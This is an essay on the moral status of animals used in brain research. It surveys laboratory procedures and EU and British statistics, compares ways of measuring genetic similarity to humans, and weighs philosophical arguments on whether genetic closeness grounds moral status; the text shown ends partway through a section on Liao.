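# The Moral Status of Animals in Neuroscience Experiments: Genetic Similarity, Sentience and the Capacity to Suffer

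## Which animals are used in brain research, and what moral status means

Much of what neuroscientists know about brains comes from experiments on living animals, including monkeys, mice, rats, fish, octopuses and flies. Researchers record the animals' brain activity, damage parts of their brains, alter their genes and, in most cases, kill them at the end to examine the tissue. The debate over these animals' moral status is about what people owe them for their own sakes, and whether people owe more to some species than to others. Laws and laboratory customs already favour some species.

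In some vision experiments, a surgeon fixes a metal plate to the skull of a rhesus macaque or a mouse and puts electrodes into its visual cortex. The animal then watches patterns on a screen, unable to turn its head, while a computer records the firing of its neurons. In Britain, a scientist needs a licence to do this to either animal. A scientist using a macaque must also show that no other species would suit the work and accept additional conditions, because British law gives extra protection to primates, cats, dogs and horses, as the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026) explain. EU law also singles out primates because of their genetic proximity to human beings, their highly developed social skills and their capacity to experience pain, suffering and distress, according to the European Commission's *Summary report on statistical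 information on the use of animals* (2026). These reasons are quite different in kind, and the last presumably gives mice some claim to protection too.

### What happens to the animals

Macaques, monkeys that weigh several kilograms, do the most demanding tasks. A surgeon attaches a head post and a recording chamber to the skull, or implants an array of electrodes in the cortex, while the animal is under general anaesthesia. The monkey learns over months of training to sit in a chair with its head fixed and to respond to images or reach for targets. The reward is usually a few drops of juice or water, and laboratories often limit what the monkey drinks outside the sessions so that it will work. The same animal may take part in experiments for years. The harms include the surgery, infection around the implant, restraint, thirst and sometimes being caged alone.

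Marmosets are much smaller monkeys that live in family groups and call to one another often, so researchers use them to study vocal communication and social behaviour. Their smooth cortex is also convenient to image through a window in the skull. In some experiments, researchers use a toxin to destroy the cells that make dopamine, which gives the marmoset symptoms like those of Parkinson's disease. The animals undergo separation from their family group as well as surgery and restraint.

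Most animals used in brain research are mice. Researchers genetically alter some of them so that their neurons glow when active or fire when exposed to light, then observe or stimulate those neurons through a glass window or an optical fibre in the skull. Other mice carry mutations that produce something like Alzheimer's disease or epilepsy. Behavioural tests can involve electric shocks to the feet, repeated defeat by a more aggressive mouse, or being put in water. The Home Office counted 93 forced swim tests in Great Britain in 2025, all on mice and all for basic research on the nervous system. In these tests, the experimenter puts an animal in water too deep for it to stand in, with no means of escape. More than half were versions of the Morris water maze, a memory test in which the mouse swims in search of a platform that the experimenter may have removed.

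Rats have larger brains than mice and learn complicated tasks readily. Researchers implant bundles of fine wires in a rat's brain to record the activity of individual cells as it explores a maze. In other experiments, they injure a nerve to model chronic pain, block an artery to cause a stroke, or run a catheter into a vein so that the rat can dose itself with cocaine or heroin. Depending on the experiment, the rat may live with pain, a lasting disability or withdrawal.

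A zebrafish larva is transparent, so a microscope can capture activity across almost its whole brain at once. Researchers set the larva in gel to keep it still, and may destroy chosen cells with a laser. They use adult zebrafish to test stress, learning and the effects of drugs. At the end of an experiment, they usually kill the fish with an overdose of anaesthetic.

Octopuses are far rarer in laboratories, and many are caught in the wild. In the classic experiments, researchers cut out lobes of the brain and then tested what the animal could still learn by sight or touch. More recently, researchers have implanted electrodes or recorded from the nerves of amputated arms. Capture and confinement add to the harm of the surgery.

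A researcher may glue a fruit fly to a holder, open the back of its head and image its brain while it walks on a floating ball. Researchers train other flies to avoid a smell by pairing it with a shock, and some flies carry genes that make their brains degenerate. Laboratories discard surplus flies in bulk. Nobody knows whether flies feel anything, so nobody knows whether any of this harms them.

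Regulators require laboratories to grade the suffering in each procedure on a species covered by the law. In Britain, most surgery under general anaesthesia with good pain relief afterwards counts as "moderate". "Severe" means a major departure from the animal's usual health and well-being. The Home Office leaves some harms that matter for brain research out of these grades, including those from transport and housing, such as being caged alone. It also does not report killing separately, so a painless death is not counted in the figures.

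### The official counts

The latest EU figures are for 2023 and include Norway. Laboratories reported 8.08 million uses of animals that year, of which 7.97 million were first uses and the rest were reuses. Without Norway, the number of animals used for the first time was 6.42 million, according to the European Animal Research Association. Basic research on the nervous system accounted for 632,968 uses, more than any other single purpose in the European Commission's breakdown. Research on human nervous and mental disorders accounted for another 239,236, bringing the two to about 11% of all uses. Laboratories graded 13.9% of the uses in basic nervous system research as severe, compared with 8.7% across all purposes.

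Laboratories in Great Britain carried out 2.54 million procedures in 2025 (Northern Ireland publishes its own figures). Of these, 1.32 million were experiments, and the rest were for creating or breeding genetically altered animals. About 710,000 of the experiments were basic research, and 24% of those, or roughly 170,000, concerned the nervous system. *Animal research statistics for Great Britain, 2025* (Hobson, 2026), written for the group Understanding Animal Research, gives the exact numbers by type of animal. The table covers every purpose, not only brain research, and its two columns measure slightly different things.

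| Animal | EU and Norway, 2023: animals used for the first time | Great Britain, 2025: experimental procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Mice | 3,560,004 | 734,967 |
| Rats | 576,826 | 120,458 |
| Zebrafish | 349,194 | part of 215,789 for all fish |
| Long-tailed (cynomolgus) macaques | 3,826 | 2,115 |
| Rhesus macaques | 165 | 50 |
| Marmosets and tamarins | 328 | 71 |
| Octopuses, squid and other cephalopods | 7,055 | none listed |
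| Fruit flies | not counted | not counted |

Most of the monkeys in these figures were probably not used in neuroscience laboratories. In Great Britain, 88% of the procedures on primates were for regulatory purposes, mainly safety tests of medicines and devices. The figures include very few rhesus macaques, the monkeys usually used for brain recording.

Even when the count is low, each animal can still bear a heavy burden. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2020/569* (2020), a single use lasts from the first intervention until the researchers finish collecting data. A macaque recorded for five years therefore counts as one use, the same as a mouse recorded for an afternoon. Researchers also reuse monkeys more often. Repeat uses made up 39.1% of all uses of rhesus macaques in the EU and Norway in 2023, compared with 1.3% for animals in general.

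The counts leave out many animals. Cephalopods are the only invertebrates on the EU's list, so fruit flies are not counted. Zebrafish are counted from five days after fertilisation, when they can feed independently, and mammals from birth. Animals killed for their tissue are mostly left out too, provided nobody has done anything painful to them beforehand. That exclusion matters in neuroscience, where a common method is to kill a mouse or rat and record from slices of its brain while the cells are still alive.

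Surplus animals are the largest group missing from the annual statistics. The European Commission's *Union overview on the implementation of Directive 2010/63/EU* (2024) reports that establishments bred and killed about 9.5 million animals for research in 2022 without using them in a procedure. About 1.6 million of them supplied organs or tissue. The annual statistics for the same year show 8.4 million animals used for the first time, which is fewer than the number of surplus animals left out. More than half of the 9.5 million came from maintaining genetically altered lines, in which some of the young are born without the genes that researchers need.

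### What moral status is

A being has moral status if others have obligations, for its own sake, about how they treat it. *Moral Status*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on bioethics, explains the idea with examples like wrecking a stranger's car, which wrongs the owner but not the car, and beating a stranger, which wrongs the person beaten. Arnason (2020), in *The Emergence and Development of Animal Research Ethics*, uses the term similarly, for the extent to which something matters morally for its own sake.

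The chapter tests the idea by imagining that someone beats an ownerless bird to death and nobody ever finds out. No property is damaged and no animal lover is offended. Most people would agree that the act is still wrong, and if it is, it must wrong the bird. In the laboratory, scientists have reasons to treat a mouse well that don't depend on its moral status, since stress spoils data and the public dislikes cruelty. Saying that the mouse has moral status means that scientists would still have a reason to treat it well if all those other reasons disappeared.

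Arnason distinguishes full moral status, which ordinary adult humans have, from a lower status and from none at all. On one view of lower status, a mouse's pain counts for less than an equal pain in a human. *Moral Status* rejects that view and holds that comparable interests count equally, whoever has them. But a person usually has more interests than a simple animal, such as friendships or finishing a project, and so has more to lose by dying. The chapter also gives some beings rights, which stop others from sacrificing them for a greater total benefit. So the claim that macaques have higher status than mice might mean that their pain counts for more, or that there are things nobody may do to them whatever the benefit. The claim that macaques have more to lose is strictly about their interests, not their status, although in practice it can lead to the same extra protection.

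Moral status alone does not settle whether a particular experiment is justified. Adult humans have full moral status and take part in medical research all the time, normally with their consent. Philosophers who agree that animals matter for their own sakes still disagree about research. In Arnason's survey of the field, Peter Singer, a utilitarian, allows an animal experiment if it does more good than harm but thinks this is very rarely so. Tom Regan, who holds that animals have rights, opposes such experiments far more strictly. Martha Nussbaum's theory of justice would rule out many human uses of animals but permit biomedical research. EU rules are closer to Singer's view, at least in form, because regulators may approve a project only if the use of animals is justified and the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms. The rules for research on people are different and would not allow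 a brain implant in an unwilling adult, however large the expected benefit.

Regulators also apply the Three Rs, which William Russell and Rex Burch proposed in 1959. Scientists should replace animals with other methods where they can, reduce the number of animals to the minimum needed for valid results, and refine procedures so that animals suffer less. In a brain-recording study, that might mean using a computer model or human volunteers for part of the work, sharing tissue between laboratories, and giving better pain relief after surgery. These aims can conflict. Using one monkey in several experiments spares other monkeys but puts that one through more procedures, which is why the EU's rules on reuse require attention to the animal's lifetime experience.

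Applying the Three Rs still requires a view about moral status. Arnason describes replacement as a move to alternative methods "or lower species". Switching from macaques to mice counts as replacement in that sense, but it is an improvement only if the mice matter less, or suffer less, than the macaques would have, by enough to outweigh any increase in the number of animals used.

### Four measures, and the difference between a ground and a proxy

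People often cite four criteria to justify ranking species. Genetic similarity is how closely a species' DNA or set of genes matches that of humans, by a stated measure. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Capacity to suffer is how bad, lasting and varied an animal's negative experiences can be. Cognitive complexity is how well an animal can reason, remember, plan, understand others and represent itself.

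A measure can bear on moral status as a ground or as a proxy. A ground is a property that itself gives a being moral status or raises it. A proxy matters only as evidence of something that matters in itself. The sound of a smoke alarm, for example, is a proxy for fire. People who hear it have reason to leave the building, but not once they find that the smoke came only from burnt toast. If they see flames in the hallway, they have reason to leave even if the alarm is silent.

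Much of the evidence about animal minds is indirect. *Moral Status* cites the finding that fish with an irritant chemical on their lips show signs of pain, and show fewer after a dose of morphine. The response to morphine suggests that the fish were in pain, but it does not itself give them moral status.

The same property can also be a proxy in one argument and a ground in another. Arnason ranks primates above all other animals except humans in cognitive ability, and presumes from this that they can also suffer more. Here intelligence is a proxy for the capacity to suffer, and the inference could be mistaken. Other philosophers hold that self-awareness and reason raise a being's moral status directly, so a clever animal that suffered no more than a mouse would still have a stronger moral claim than the mouse.

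Genetic proximity to humans, one of the EU's reasons for protecting monkeys, can be read as a ground for moral status or as a proxy for one. If it is a ground, the macaque in the opening example deserves more protection than the mouse even if the two suffer equally and think equally well. If it is a proxy, it is a reason to expect more suffering or more thought in the macaque, and better evidence about the mouse could weaken or remove that reason.

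## How genetic similarity is measured, and how it ranks laboratory species

EU law gives the genetic proximity of monkeys to humans as a reason for protecting them, but it does not define the term. Geneticists can measure it in at least four ways. They can line up corresponding stretches of two species' DNA and count the letters that match. They can measure how much DNA is found in only one of the species or cannot be lined up. They can count how many human genes have an orthologue in the other species, meaning a gene that descends from the same ancestral gene. They can also estimate phylogenetic distance, which is how long ago the two species last shared an ancestor. A chimpanzee is closer to humans than a zebrafish is on all four measures, but whether a mouse is closer than a dog depends on the measure.

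### One pair of sequences, two percentages

DNA is a string of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T, and the human genome is about three billion letters long. Suppose that a human and another animal had these two short sequences, which are invented:

```
Human:  GATTACCAGTCCTGAAGCTTACGGA
Other:  GATCACCAGT-----AGCTTACGGA
```

The dashes stand for five letters that the other animal lacks. The two animals' letters match at 19 of the other 20 positions. The exception is the fourth, where the human has a T and the other animal has a C. Comparing only those 20 positions gives a similarity of 95%. Counting the five missing letters as differences lowers it to 76%, or 19 matches in 25 positions.

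Both figures are correct. There is also a case for counting the whole gap as one difference, because a single mutation probably added or removed all five letters. That gives two differences in 25 positions, or 92% similarity. *Human and Chimpanzee* (2025), an article on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, argues that the number of mutations is what matters for working out how closely two species are related. Someone who wants to know how much of the two texts is the same might reasonably prefer to count every letter.

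Gaps complicate the comparison, and so do mutations that duplicate stretches of DNA, move them elsewhere or reverse them. *Human and chimp genome comparison* (2025), a post by the biologist Jerry Coyne on Why Evolution Is True, includes a made-up example in which 11 of 34 letters have been reversed. The similarity falls to about 68%, although every letter is still there.

### Why the "99 per cent" figure for chimpanzees changed

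The claim that humans and chimpanzees share about 99% of their DNA comes from comparing only the letters that line up. The Panda's Thumb cites a 2018 study in which 1.27% of those letters differed between humans and chimpanzees, 1.61% between humans and gorillas, and 3.12% between humans and orangutans. For comparison, any two people match at about 99.9% of their letters, according to Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?*

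For a long time, researchers had to leave much repetitive DNA out of their comparisons. Older machines read DNA in short pieces, and where the same sequence repeats many times, researchers could not tell where each piece belonged. Newer machines can read more than 100,000 letters at a stretch. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) used these machines to assemble nearly complete genomes for the chimpanzee, the bonobo, the gorilla, two species of orangutan and the siamang, a kind of gibbon. They found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome either did not align with another species' genome or had no simple one-to-one match in it. These regions covered 5 to 15 times as much DNA as the single-letter differences.

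The Panda's Thumb puts the total difference between humans and chimpanzees in the new data at roughly 13% to 15%, which is where headlines about "85% similarity" come from. Figures of 5% or 10% come from comparisons that include some of the difficult regions. The older figure of about 99% similarity still holds for the DNA letters that line up.

Part of the larger figure is due to the difficulty of aligning repetitive DNA, as Yoo and colleagues acknowledge. Repetitive DNA also varies a great deal within a species. By the same measure, chimpanzee genomes differ from one another by 8.8% and gorilla genomes by up to 13.8%, so two gorilla genomes can differ about as much as a human genome and a chimpanzee genome.

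The gaps alone rank the great apes differently from the aligned letters, so they are an exception to Coyne's claim that the family tree comes out the same whichever method is used. The gap figure is highest for humans and gorillas, at 17.9% to 27.3%, even though the orangutan line split from the human line about 8 million years before the gorilla line did. Satellite DNA, short sequences repeated over and over, probably explains some of this. It makes up 13% of the gorilla genome and only 4.9% of the Bornean orangutan's.

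### Counting shared genes

Genes make up a small part of the genome and change more slowly than most of the rest. Yoo and colleagues found counterparts for 99.0% to 99.6% of human genes in the ape genomes. Even the zebrafish has at least one orthologue for 71% of human genes and 82% of the genes linked to human disease, according to *Modeling Lysosomal Storage Diseases in the Zebrafish*. A common estimate for the fruit fly is around 60%.

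These percentages depend on how complete the genome is and on what counts as a match. Kirkness, Bafna and colleagues (2003), in *The dog genome*, surveyed a standard poodle's DNA and found at least fragments of orthologues for 18,473 of 24,567 human genes. That is 75%, hardly more than the zebrafish's share, but the true figure must be higher because the survey was a rough draft that missed parts of the genome. What counts as a match is less clear in zebrafish, because their ancestors' whole genome was duplicated. *Zebrafish as a Neuroblastoma Model* counts 9,528 human genes with a single zebrafish equivalent and 3,105 with several, and those several copies may since have taken on different functions.

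An orthologue count also treats a gene as shared whether the two species' versions are identical or have changed a lot. *Apparent differences between human and chimp proteomes are reduced* reports that 29% of the proteins humans and chimpanzees make from matching genes are identical, and the others differ slightly.

### Why a dog can look closer to humans than a mouse does

Mice and rats are slightly closer relatives of humans than dogs are, because the dog lineage split from the human lineage earlier. *Dog as an Outgroup to Human and Mouse* (Lunter, 2007) dates the dog's split to 85 to 95 million years ago and the rodents' to roughly 80 million. The rodent date applies to both mice and rats, which shared their ancestors until about 16 million years ago.

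Human DNA nevertheless matches dog DNA more closely than it matches mouse DNA. Kirkness and colleagues found this when they compared a poodle's genome with the human and mouse genomes, according to *New method yields a glimpse at canine genome*, a news item published at the time by the American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA).

This is because rodent DNA has changed faster. In DNA that natural selection leaves alone, letters have changed about three times as fast in rodents as in humans, according to *Comparative analysis of processed ribosomal protein pseudogenes in four mammalian genomes*. One suggested reason is that rodents breed so young that they go through more generations in the same period. Stretches of DNA that mice, humans and dogs have all kept between their genes had also decayed twice as fast in the mouse as in the other two species, according to a report on the poodle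 survey in Genome Biology (2003).

A rough calculation shows that a small difference in the speed of genetic change can reverse the ranking. Suppose the human and dog lines split 90 million years ago, the human and mouse lines split 80 million years ago, and each line gains one unit of change per million years. Humans and dogs are then 180 units apart and humans and mice are 160 units apart, so the mouse looks closer to humans. If the mouse line changes twice as fast, humans and mice are 80 plus 160, or 240, units apart, and the dog looks closer. The order reverses once the mouse line changes more than 25% faster than the other two.

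The published distances fit this, although they come from different kinds of DNA. Liu, Matukumalli and colleagues (2006), in *Genomic divergences among cattle, dog and human estimated from large-scale alignments*, found between 0.32 and 0.37 changes per letter for each pair of those three species. *Development of a Zebrafish S1500+ Sentinel Gene Set for High-Throughput Transcriptomics* gives 0.5 changes per letter for humans and mice, and 1.8 for humans and zebrafish. The number can be more than one because the same letter can change repeatedly. The mouse figure covers only DNA free of selection, which changes faster than the rest, so comparing it with the dog figure probably exaggerates how much further mice are from humans than dogs are. *ntSynt* reports differences of up to 18.8% among humans, mice and rats, using a quicker method that compares short strings of letters without aligning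 them. All of these numbers can be compared only very loosely with the chimpanzee's 1.27%.

The mismatch between DNA and ancestry has even misled biologists about the family tree. In *A Phylogenomic Study of Human, Dog, and Mouse*, Cannarozzi, Schneider and Gonnet (2007) compared thousands of genes and wrongly concluded that dogs are more closely related to humans than mice are. They used several methods, based on changes in proteins, "silent" changes in DNA and the order of genes, hoping that no single error would affect them all, but every method gave the same answer.

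Lunter argued that the result was an artefact. Cannarozzi and colleagues had compared the three lines with a more distant relative, usually the opossum, to find which had split off first. But DNA has only four letters, so two lines that have both changed a lot will share some by chance. A tree-building method can count these matches as inherited and place the fast-changing mouse too near the opossum. More data does not help, because the chance matches increase along with the inherited ones.

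For his own test, Lunter used transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that copy themselves into new places in the genome. Two species can carry a copy in the same place if they inherited it from a shared ancestor. In one family of these elements, more than 20% of the DNA lined up between humans and mice, but less than 3% did in any comparison involving dogs. This would fit an element that was mainly active after the dog line split off and before humans and rodents separated. Eight other families showed the same pattern, and none supported a different tree. A tree in *OrthoMaM*, a database of matching genes, also grouped rodents with primates, and dogs with cattle. It was built from 118 gene segments in 12 mammals and had full statistical support for both groupings.

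I would expect pigs to behave like dogs here, and they do.

 

Pigs belong to the same large branch of mammals as dogs and cattle, and they are more distantly related to humans than mice are. However, Jørgensen, Hobolth and colleagues (2005), in *Comparative analysis of protein coding sequences*, compared human, mouse and pig genes and found that most of the resulting trees grouped humans with pigs rather than with mice.

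### Why a genome-wide percentage says little about brains

About 98% of the human genome does not code for proteins, and much of that DNA seems to do nothing. Some of it acts as switches that control which cells make each protein, when they make it and how much. Changing one letter in a switch can alter the activity of many genes, while losing a thousand letters from a repetitive stretch may have no effect. A similarity percentage that counts every letter equally gives the second change a thousand times the weight of the first.

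An adult human brain weighs 1,300 to 1,400 grams and a chimpanzee's about 400, although their aligned DNA is about 99% the same. Yoo and colleagues list a few genes found only in humans, including *NOTCH2NL*, that other researchers have linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex. Coyne is wary of such claims, recalling that people called *FOXP2* "the language gene" because it seemed to have evolved unusually fast in humans, until later research showed that the apparent burst was an artefact. Average gene activity is also a poor guide to differences between brains. The Panda's Thumb cites a 2005 study which found that humans and chimpanzees differ particularly little in gene activity in the brain, where one might expect the largest difference.

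Orthologue counts have a different weakness, in that many of the genes humans share with zebrafish and flies do jobs nearly every complex cell needs, such as copying DNA or releasing energy from food. Plants have versions of many of these genes too, which is the basis for the popular claim that humans share half their genes with bananas.

### How the species rank

Phylogenetic distance and aligned DNA are the easiest measures to apply across all the laboratory species. The rhesus macaque genome, published in 2007, matches the human genome at about 93% of aligned letters. The same study dated the split between the two lineages to about 25 million years ago. The marmoset's lineage split from ours earlier, roughly 40 million years ago. These dates are estimates and are less certain than the order of the splits.

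| Species | Last ancestor shared with humans | Rank by ancestry | Rank by aligned DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 5.5–6.3 million years ago | 1 | 1 |
| Macaques | about 25 million | 2 | 2 |
| Marmoset | about 40 million | 3 | 3 |
| Mouse and rat | about 80 million | 4 | 5 |
| Dog and pig | 85–95 million | 5 | 4 |
| Zebrafish | about 450 million | 6 | 6 |
| Octopus and fruit fly | more than 550 million | 7 | 7 (most DNA too different to align) |

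The only change in the ranking is that the rodents swap places with the dog and the pig. Their splits from the human lineage are 5 to 15 million years apart, a short gap compared with the roughly 40 million years between the marmoset's split and the mouse's. The octopus and the fruit fly tie on ancestry because they share the same last common ancestor with humans, but an octopus has about 500 million neurons and a fruit fly about 140,000.

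## Whether genetic closeness can itself give an animal moral status

Campaigners for apes and monkeys often point out how much DNA these animals share with us. It is easy to turn this into an argument for protecting them:

1. Great apes share more of our genes than other animals do.
2. The more of our genes a being shares, the higher its moral status.
3. So great apes have higher moral status than other animals.

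The same reasoning puts macaques above mice and mice above zebrafish. The first premise is true enough on the usual measures, and the conclusion follows from the premises. Whether the argument is sound therefore depends on the second premise, that genetic closeness is a ground of moral status and not merely evidence of it.

The premise that genetic closeness gives an animal moral status needs a measure of closeness, and each choice has odd results. Measured by aligned DNA, dogs are closer to humans than mice are, because mouse DNA has changed faster, perhaps because rodents breed so young. If status depended on aligned DNA, mice might therefore matter more today had their ancestors bred later in life, even if mice felt and behaved exactly the same. Ranking by ancestry avoids this problem, but it makes status depend only on the family tree, not on the DNA itself.

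The measured genetic similarity between humans and chimpanzees falls from about 99% to roughly 86% once geneticists count the DNA that doesn't line up. If genetic closeness itself gave animals moral status, the lower figure should make people wonder whether chimpanzees matter a little less than they had thought. Counting only the order of species would avoid this problem, since chimpanzees still come first. But an animal's status would then depend on which other species exist, so the extinction of chimpanzees and bonobos would raise the gorilla's status.

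### Human cells and aliens

Suppose a technician grows cells from a patient's skin in a dish. The cells' DNA is fully human, so they are genetically closer to us than any chimpanzee is, but they feel nothing. If the technician throws them away, she may wrong the patient, who might have wanted them kept, but hardly anyone would say that she wrongs the cells. Yet the second premise, as it stands, implies that the cells have higher moral status than any ape.

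The obvious repair is to say that genetic closeness to humans raises the moral status of a creature that can already feel, but doesn't create that status. A macaque's pain and a mouse's pain would then both count, but the macaque's would count for more because macaques are more closely related to us. The cells in the dish are no objection to this version, because it applies only to creatures that can feel.

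A better test of the repaired premise is an imaginary animal from another planet whose mind is just like a macaque's, with the same fear, pain and attachment to its companions. Life began separately on its planet, so it shares no ancestor with anything on Earth. The premise implies that the macaque has a higher moral status than this animal, even though they differ in nothing that either could notice. It is hard to say what the alien lacks that would make its pain matter less.

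In a chapter of Cavalieri and Singer's *The Great Ape Project* (1993), Richard Dawkins suggests that the octopus lineage could easily have evolved brains and feelings to rival ours. Such an octopus would still be no more closely related to us than a fruit fly is. Dawkins thinks the mere possibility of such an animal shows that kinship with humans is incidental to moral status.

Ranking animals by their closeness to "our" genes also makes the result depend on who does the ranking. An alien philosopher could use the same argument with alien genes and put humans at the bottom. The two philosophers could not both be right unless moral status is relative to whoever is judging, and accepting that means giving up the idea that a being has moral status for its own sake. A defender could instead say that the human genome is special, but would then need a reason other than that it is ours.

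In another chapter of the same book, the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that human power over other species is a matter of luck. He imagines invading aliens, vampires and future apes treating us as we treat apes now, and observes that we would not accept their greater power as a justification. Presumably we would not accept their genetic difference from us as a justification either.

Intuitions about aliens may not be very reliable, since nobody has met one. But anyone who defends the moral importance of genetic closeness needs a case in which it matters even though minds, relationships and everything else are equal, and such cases are hard to find among real animals too.

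### The charge of speciesism

Critics of this way of thinking often call it speciesism, a term the psychologist Richard Ryder coined in 1970 and Peter Singer made famous. In a passage quoted in Catholic Moral Theology's *Why Christians Should Reject Speciesism*, Singer defines it as a prejudice or bias in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of others. He thinks people who give an animal's pain less weight because of its species make the same mistake as racists, who give a person's pain less weight because of race, although the pain is no less bad.

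Singer holds that killing a human is usually more serious than killing an animal, but he bases this on self-awareness, rationality and similar mental powers. These are features of the individual, and being human does not guarantee them.

The philosopher James Rachels reaches a similar position from Aristotle's principle that like cases should be treated alike. In *The Great Ape Project*, he takes this to mean that anyone who treats two individuals differently must point to a difference between them that is relevant to that treatment. An ape's inability to read is a good reason not to give it a right to higher education, but no reason to cage it. By the same principle, someone who is willing to implant electrodes in a mouse but not in a macaque needs a difference that bears on the surgery, such as how much fear or pain each animal would feel. The percentage of DNA each animal shares with humans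 does not bear on it directly.

A scale of genetic closeness isn't quite speciesism in Singer's sense, because it favours some other species as well as our own. But the biologist Jared Diamond, in his chapter of the collection, raises the possibility that special rights for our closest genetic relatives are just "naked selfishness, re-emerging in a new disguise". He thinks intelligence, social relationships and the capacity for pain make a more objective case for chimpanzees.

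The comparison with racism assumes that being related to someone is morally irrelevant, which defenders of closeness deny. We don't usually call a father prejudiced for feeding his own children first. The better defences of closeness, or of favouring humans, start from cases like this.

### Loyalty to relatives

If people may favour their families, perhaps they may favour their wider biological family as well. The philosopher Stephen Clark defends a version of this view in *The Great Ape Project*, and he thinks the family includes the other apes. He argues that a species is a lineage, held together by descent and not by a nature that all its members share. This matters politically because people who have wanted to oppress or exterminate others have often begun by saying the victims were different, or less rational. Resemblance is easy to deny, but common descent is a historical fact that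 protects everyone in the family, including those who would fail a test of intelligence.

Family loyalty does not work like moral status, although basing status on genetic closeness is attractive, especially as an account of why human rights should not depend on ability. It also allows for degrees, since some relatives are closer than others. But a mother who saves her own daughter from a fire before a stranger's daughter need not believe that the other girl matters less. The other girl's mother should do the reverse, and a firefighter with no connection to either child has no reason to prefer one. If the mother's preference reflected a difference in the girls' moral status, the firefighter should have the same preference.

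Genes may not even be what justifies the mother's preference. An adopted child has the same claim on her parents as a biological child, and a sperm donor usually has fewer duties to his offspring than the man who raises them. A defender can answer that shared descent still counts for something, since some people feel an obligation to a half-brother they have only just discovered. Even so, the obligation fades quickly as kinship grows more distant. Most people feel little duty to a fifth cousin, with whom they share ancestors six generations back. Dawkins puts our common ancestor with the chimpanzee about half a million generations back. If family duty fades at anything like the usual rate, practically none is left by then, and it can hardly matter that the macaque is more closely related to us than the mouse is.

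Partiality also has limits. It may allow a father to spend his money on his own child when a stranger's child needs it more, but not to take the stranger's kidney. Most brain experiments on animals are more like taking the kidney, because they harm one creature to benefit others. At most, kinship could be a reason to choose the mouse over the macaque if one of them will be used anyway and they would suffer equally. Even then, the reason would come from the scientist's loyalties, and the mouse would have no less claim than the macaque to be left alone.

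### Williams on the human prejudice

Bernard Williams offers a more ambitious defence of favouring humans in *The Human Prejudice* (2008). He argues that his critics misunderstand people who put human beings first. These people mean that humans are more important *to us*, which is unsurprising when everyone in the discussion is human. They need not believe that humans are important to the universe, and Williams thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which anything could be important or unimportant.

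Williams thinks that "it's a human being" works as a reason without further support. If we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, we send help without asking how clever they are. He thinks this differs from racism and sexism because racists and sexists, when pressed for a justification, usually made false claims about their victims' intellectual or moral weakness. People who put humans first don't generally feel the need for such claims. Williams admits that this does not prove they are free of prejudice, but he thinks his opponents are no better placed. If they say that self-awareness is what matters, he asks why, and suspects the answer is that human beings happen to value it.

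Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, describes the example that ends Williams's essay, in which wise and benevolent aliens arrive and conclude that the universe would be better without us, or at least without some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams suspects that anyone who rejects loyalty to the species would have to side with the aliens. Singer accepts this, saying that if a fair-minded and well-informed judge found that removing humanity was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should overcome our tribal instinct and agree. Williams sees this answer as a reason to doubt Singer's theory, while Singer thinks taking morality seriously requires it. Grau doubts that arguments will ever settle the disagreement.

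Julian Savulescu, a bioethicist, objects that species membership is arbitrary. He says being human is merely a matter of having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed, and neither has any moral significance. He imagines discovering that half of the people around us are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't care much, which he takes to show that species doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that Williams meant the everyday concept of a human being, not the biologist's. The everyday concept is much older than genetics and already has moral content, and we would still count the silicon people as human in that sense.

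Grau's reply may well save Williams's view, but it does so by giving up genetic closeness as the criterion, since it includes the silicon people, who share none of our DNA. Williams's defence also gives no way to rank other animals by their closeness to us, because a macaque is no more a human being than a mouse is. It is openly a claim about what matters to humans, so someone could accept all of it and still think that a monkey and a mouse have exactly the same moral status in themselves. Williams himself believed that our sympathies should extend to other animals, and Grau finds the arguments against factory farming "utterly convincing".

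### Belonging to the right kind

Carl Cohen, a philosopher who defended animal research, argued in *The Case for the Use of Animals in Biomedical Research* (1986) that rights belong only to beings of a kind that can make and respond to moral claims. Humans are of that kind and, as far as we know, no animals are. In his view, a baby or a person with a severe cognitive impairment still has rights, because human beings in general are capable of morality. He thought that we also have obligations to animals, including a duty not to make them suffer needlessly, but that animals have no rights against us.

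Rachels had answered arguments of this sort in an earlier book, *Created from Animals* (1990). He imagined a chimpanzee that learns to read, discusses science and literature, and asks to attend university. It would be absurd to turn it away because other chimpanzees can't do these things. He concluded that individuals should be treated according to what they are like, not what is normal for their group.

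University places depend on ability in a way that basic rights do not, as Cohen's defenders can point out, but this doesn't explain why a group's normal abilities should settle the basic rights of a member who lacks them. Every individual also belongs to many groups. An infant is a human, a primate, a mammal and a being that cannot yet speak, and Cohen's defenders have to explain why being human settles its rights and belonging to the other groups doesn't.

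Genetic closeness plays almost no part in Cohen's argument. He bases rights on whether a being belongs to a kind capable of morality. Aliens of such a kind would have rights even with no human DNA, while chimpanzees and zebrafish would both lack them.

### Liao's genes for moral agency

The philosopher S. Matthew Liao comes closest to treating genes themselves as a ground for moral status. Like Cohen, he wants virtually all human beings to have rights, but he does not appeal to the abilities of other members of the group. As Grau (2010) explains in *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao's Genetic Account*, Liao holds that an organism has rights if it has the genetic basis for moral agency, meaning the genes that normally allow a creature to act morally. These genes must be active and working together in the organism, so a loose set of them in a test tube would presumably not count.

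The organism need not be a moral agent, or even have the potential to become one, to have rights. An infant with brain damage can have rights because the relevant genes are intact, even though the damage prevents them from having their usual effect. In Liao's example, a human and a turtle are both about to be hit by traffic, and a passer-by can save only one. She should save the human, because the human has rights and the turtle does not.

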